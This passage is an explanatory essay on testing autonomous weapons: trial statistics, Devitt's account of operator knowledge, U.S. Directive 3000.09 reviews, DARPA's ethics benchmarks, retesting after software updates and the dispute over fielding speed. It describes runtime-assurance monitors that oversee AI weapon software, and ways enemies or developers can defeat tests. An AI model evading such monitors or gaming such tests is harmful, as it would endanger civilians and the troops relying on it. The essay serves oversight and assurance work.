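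A month later the hospital next door starts receiving blood by drone, and the gun shoots the deliveries down. The gun is following its specification, whose writers put "drones" when they meant hostile drones, because only the enemy flew drones there at the time. Improving the gun would make matters worse, since one that shot down every drone would stop every delivery. A gun can also fail verification and still suit its users. One that takes three seconds to stop fails, but it may suit a crew that never needs it to stop in less than ten seconds.

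Testers who work only from the specification won't find this kind of mistake, because they take their definition of success from it. They need to watch ordinary crews use the gun at a real depot, with whatever else flies there. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had likewise met the system's written criteria for a missile.

The U.S. Department of Defense counts both kinds of fault as failures. Its Directive 3000.09 (2023) defines failure to include a system's inability to "perform as intended or designed", which covers the blood deliveries. The definition also covers failures caused by operator error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations, so a tester can't discard a trial because a decoy caused the mistake.

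### How many clean trials are enough

Firing at none of 5,000 birds does not show that the gun never fires at birds. If its chance of firing at any one bird is p, and the trials are independent, the chance that n birds all pass safely is (1 − p)^n. Testers then ask how large p could be before so clean a record became a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound. For 5,000 birds it is about one in 1,700, so the gun meets its limit of one in 1,000. The 95% means that a gun that fired at at least one bird in 1,700 would produce such a clean record in at most one test out of 20. It is not the probability that this particular gun is good enough.

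Stricter limits take far more trials, and each failure along the way adds to the number. These figures are approximate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| **1 in 1,000** | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| **1 in 10,000** | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

Requiring 30,000 clean trials will also fail many weapons that meet the limit. A weapon that fails once in 20,000 trials fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing. One that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows has a 74% chance. A developer whose weapon fails will be tempted to change something trivial and try again. Testers have to count every attempt, because a weapon with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of a clean run on each attempt but a 40% chance of at least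 one clean run in ten attempts.

Testers can also easily count the same evidence many times. If they film 300 lorries and run 100 frames of each through the recognition software, they get 30,000 results. But software that identifies a lorry correctly in one frame will probably do so in the next, so the results may provide little more evidence than 300 trials. Even with no errors, 300 trials rule out only an error rate above one in 100.

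Testers cannot fire 30,000 missiles to measure how often they fail. They can carry the sensors past objects with no warhead attached, and they can run millions of simulations. But a simulation contains only what its programmers thought to include, so it is better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. Testers looking for failures choose the hardest cases they can think of, so the failure rate they find is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

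Even 30,000 real trials support a conclusion only about conditions like those of the test. If all of them took place by day, they set no upper bound on the failure rate at night. An enemy makes this worse, because the calculation treats failures as chance events and an enemy can cause them deliberately. Suppose an unusual paint scheme makes the software fail, and only one vehicle in 10,000 has it. An enemy who discovers this can paint every vehicle that way.

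### An average score and a particular place

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a weapon is reliable and suited to its setting. Western philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, so an operator who trusts a weapon without good reason may not know that it will work, even if it does. In one of Devitt's examples, a soldier correctly believes a person is a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. The belief is true but poorly justified, since the charity also helps fighters.

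An average test score can be a poor reason of the same sort. Here is an invented record of one weapon's trials.

| Setting | Trials | Mistakes | Mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open desert** | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| **Farmland** | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| **Town** | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| **All settings** | 10,000 | 28 | 0.28% |

The weapon is right 99.7% of the time on average, mainly because the testers spent most of their time in the desert. An operator who relies on that figure would trust the weapon as much in the town as in the desert, but that trust is justified only in the desert.

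Devitt takes a stricter test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Devitt imagines a combatant in a tank whose data feed shows civilians walking past a target. An enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there anyway. The combatant's belief is true, and it is reasonable because the feed has always been reliable, but they would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. The average score also fails this test, because it would still be about 98.8% if the weapon had made a mistake in all 100 of the town trials.

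The evidence for trusting a weapon can also disappear during a mission. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets by combining its own vision with a human operator's judgement and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, it has only its vision, which may not be enough to justify a strike, and it may have to withdraw. Trials that used all three sources would not show how well the drone identifies targets by vision alone.

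Soldiers could object that a demand for knowledge would stop them using any weapon, because none has been tested in the town they are about to enter. Devitt does not insist on certainty, and proposes a partly Bayesian approach in which people adjust their confidence as evidence comes in. In practice, operators would see the weapon's record in similar conditions and the number of trials. Even with no failures in the town, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3%, because there were only 100 trials.

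### American tests and senior reviews

The U.S. Department of Defense applies its testing rules to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever process it uses to buy them. Each programme must verify and validate the weapon's hardware and software, and test the weapon during development and in realistic operational conditions. Testers must analyse unexpected emergent behaviour and repeatedly test the system's resistance to cyberattack. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

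Autonomous weapons outside the exempt groups need the two senior approvals described earlier. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the test plans and the design, and check whether the design "accounts for risks to non-targets". Before the weapon enters service, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research, and the reviewers check that the tests covered possible enemy actions, that crews have demonstrated they can exercise judgement over the weapon's use, and that a monitoring scheme is ready to detect changes in its surroundings, data and use. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

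The directive does not specify a number of trials. It requires testing to be sufficient for "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", which sensibly means more evidence for a weapon whose mistakes would kill more people. But testers cannot calculate how many trials they need until someone chooses the failure rate to rule out. The directive contains no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though the research chief is supposed to oversee how they are set.

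The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The testing rules still apply, and the Pentagon's operational test office must still judge whether the weapons it oversees have met them. But the officials who would have carried out the review no longer have to check the results. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to Congress, including the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

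A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review if the Department does not intend it to work autonomously in any of its modes. Just Security reports that the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. The category depends on the crew's orders, as it does for the homing missiles that the Department classes as semi-autonomous, so a drone like this could reach the troops without a senior review. Commanders need specific approval to use it autonomously later, but the rule works only if they recognise that they are doing so.

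Later guidance deals more directly with AI. The Department's 2025 guidance on AI-enabled systems advises testers to keep training and test data separate, because if a program is tested on pictures from its training, the score partly measures memory. Its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems describes runtime assurance, in which a simple, thoroughly testable program monitors the complex one and takes over if the complex program goes outside safe bounds. The Institute for Law & AI lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

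### Scoring ethical behaviour

The directive also tells officials to turn the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI into "concrete, testable requirements". ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a programme DARPA started in 2024, could help with this. Its seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, are developing benchmarks rather than weapons. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The contractors use simulations to vary a scenario and make it steadily harder. When DARPA announced the contractors, it described these aims and methods but gave no scores.

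The graded scenarios are the most promising part of the idea. Testers might begin with a military lorry on an empty road, then add a house, then people outside it, and finally a driver who climbs out with raised hands. Knowing the step at which a weapon starts to behave wrongly is more useful to its developers than a single score. Rating the difficulty separately also prevents a system from earning a high score on easy scenarios.

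A high score can still hide a serious fault. Suppose a system acts acceptably in 190 of 200 scenarios, and the other ten are the only ones in which somebody surrenders. It scores 95%, yet it breaks the law every time the rule on surrender applies. Somebody also has to decide which actions are acceptable. That is often clear for the rule of distinction, but on proportionality, a benchmark that allows only one answer has the same weakness as Arkin's grid, and measures agreement with the people who wrote it. Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, measures agreement explicitly. It studies battlefield medical triage, where experts differ, and scores how closely an algorithm's choices match those of trusted human decision-makers.

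A low score in simulation is stronger evidence of how a system will perform in the field than a high score. A system that fires at a surrendering person in a simulation with clear visibility is unlikely to do better in smoke. A system that holds fire in that simulation can apply the rule when the signs are clear, but its sensors may still miss raised hands in smoke.

### Updates and learning in the field

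If engineers change the software after 30,000 failure-free trials, those trials no longer show how often the weapon will fail. The U.S. Department of Defense therefore requires testers to check that any change made after initial operational testing has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools where feasible and identify any new operating state. The department's operational test director can order further tests of each new state, and changes in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

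These rules are easiest to apply to software with a fixed list of modes, such as searching and tracking. Retraining a recognition program may change which buses it mistakes for troop carriers without changing any mode. The general duty to test changes covers this case but requires only "appropriate" testing.

Rerunning the old trials takes few resources and shows whether old mistakes have returned, but it reveals few new ones. Once developers have used those trials to correct the software, a good result on them is weak evidence of how it will perform in other situations. War also limits the time for testing. If a full test takes a month and the enemy's tactics force an update every two weeks, the troops will never have a fully tested version. The Department wants both quick reprogramming and retesting, and the directive does not rank one above the other.

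A weapon that learns during operations could become a new version after every mission. Testers would have to examine the learning process, using many sequences of experience, including some that an enemy might arrange. It is much simpler to collect data in the field, retrain the software at home, test it and send it out as an ordinary update. Runtime assurance is a partial alternative, because the monitor can stay the same while the program it checks changes. But the monitor, like any operating limit, can depend only on what the weapon can measure.

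Suppliers could also change software after testing. The White House wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves.

### The dispute over speed

The Trump administration treats delay as a danger in itself. The White House memorandum says that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It argues that AI can protect American troops and make operations more precise and less harmful to civilians. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that service members deserve the "most reliable AI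 in the world".

The Pentagon has set short deadlines. Its new command, which will combine the armed forces' scattered drone efforts, should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

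Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose the depot gun would save two soldiers a month, so that another month of testing would mean two more deaths. If the tests have a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people, they save three lives on average and are worth the wait. If the fault would kill only ten people, they save one life on average, and the army should field the gun without waiting. But nobody knows these numbers until after the tests.

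Senator Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asks what would offset the risks if the updated directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement, and doubts that 90 days allow enough analysis. He warns of mistaken attacks on American or allied troops and of civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. A host country might respond to such an incident by restricting access to its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asks whether the Pentagon has assessed this threat and briefed allies, and who is responsible for limiting civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported the week after the letter that none had arrived.

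The letter objects to changes that the Pentagon had not yet made. The memorandum calls for "rigorous" measures, including testing and validation, and does not order shorter tests. It also calls for AI systems to be reliable, meaning that they work under given conditions, and robust, which includes working outside the conditions they were meant for. Gallego's point about manipulation would hold even if the Pentagon kept all its current tests, because a low rate of accidental failure is little protection against an enemy who can cause the failure at will.

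Funding may matter more than the wording of the directive. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's June draft of the defence bill would give the office more duties, put the senior review into law, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so recording them can reveal a dangerous fault before it kills anyone. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the bill on 8 December.

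Armed forces can recover some of the lost time by fielding a weapon early for a narrow use. The army could install the depot gun now at a site where no friendly drones fly, with an operator ready to stop it, and extend its use as it completes more trials. The commanders who urgently requested the gun would then have to keep to those limits even when the attacks got worse.
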